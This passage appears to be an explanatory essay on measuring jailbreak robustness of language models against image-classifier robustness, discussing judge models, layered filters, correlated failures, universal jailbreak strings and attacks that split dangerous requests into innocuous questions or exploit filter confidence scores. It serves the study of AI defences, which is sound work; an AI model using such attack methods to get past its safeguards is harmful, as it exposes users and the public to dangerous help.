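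An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong answer. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model to judge, and many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being safe.

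Researchers also have to measure usefulness, since a model that refuses everything would be perfectly safe by some measures but worthless. This is also hard, because people use language models for an unlimited range of tasks, whereas a classifier has a fixed test for ordinary accuracy. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

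One objection Rando and colleagues consider is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classification. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, whereas a language model should never give instructions for building explosives. They reply that an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it difficult even to check that a model never reveals the information.

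Another objection, which seems right, is that the field looks worse because it has taken on a more realistic problem. But taking on a more realistic problem does not by itself improve the defences.

### Do layered safeguards make attacks harder?

Companies increasingly protect their models with several safeguards at once, such as safety training combined with filters. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems clearly help protect users from harmful content. They also accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they see little improvement against the strongest attacks.

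How much the layers add depends on whether they fail together. Suppose that three safeguards each stop 90% of attempts. If their failures are independent, the share of attempts that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

and an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the same texts get past all three, one attempt in ten succeeds and about ten are enough.

Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters, so the filters were far from independent. However, their automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a company can hide from its users. Without those scores, an attacker would need more trial and error, and the company would have more chances to notice. The researchers acknowledge that even the filters that failed in these tests can stop careless attackers.

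Neither paper measures how much extra work layered safeguards create for attackers. That work helps against people who try a few known jailbreaks and give up. It is less reassuring against someone who wants help with a catastrophic crime and has the time and money to keep trying, since one success may be enough. Rando and colleagues add that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems, so the added safeguards also make it harder to find out how well a model is protected.

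### Can one scale cover both problems?

A classifier with 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not necessarily safer than a language model with a 50% jailbreak success rate, because the classifier's figure holds only for changes of up to 8/255. The jailbreak figure usually has no such limit, and it depends on how long the attacker tried and who judged the answers.

Errors in image classifiers and language models also have different consequences. Robust accuracy is measured per image, and the attacker normally has to find a new change for each one. But a single jailbreak text can work for many requests, as Kolter and colleagues showed in 2023, so an attacker who finds one weakness may gain access to much of what the model can do.

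Comparisons over time are also difficult for language models. RobustBench has used the same limits and basic attacks since 2020, so a higher score usually means a better model, but attacks on language models have changed along with the defences. The measured success rate of attacks on Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96% because the researchers used a better attack, not because the defence had become worse.

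A fixed limit, such as a maximum number of words an attacker may add, could make tests of language models more comparable. Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems for scientific work because researchers could at least tell whether they were making progress. Real attackers would ignore the limit, just as they could always ignore limits on how much an image's pixels may change.
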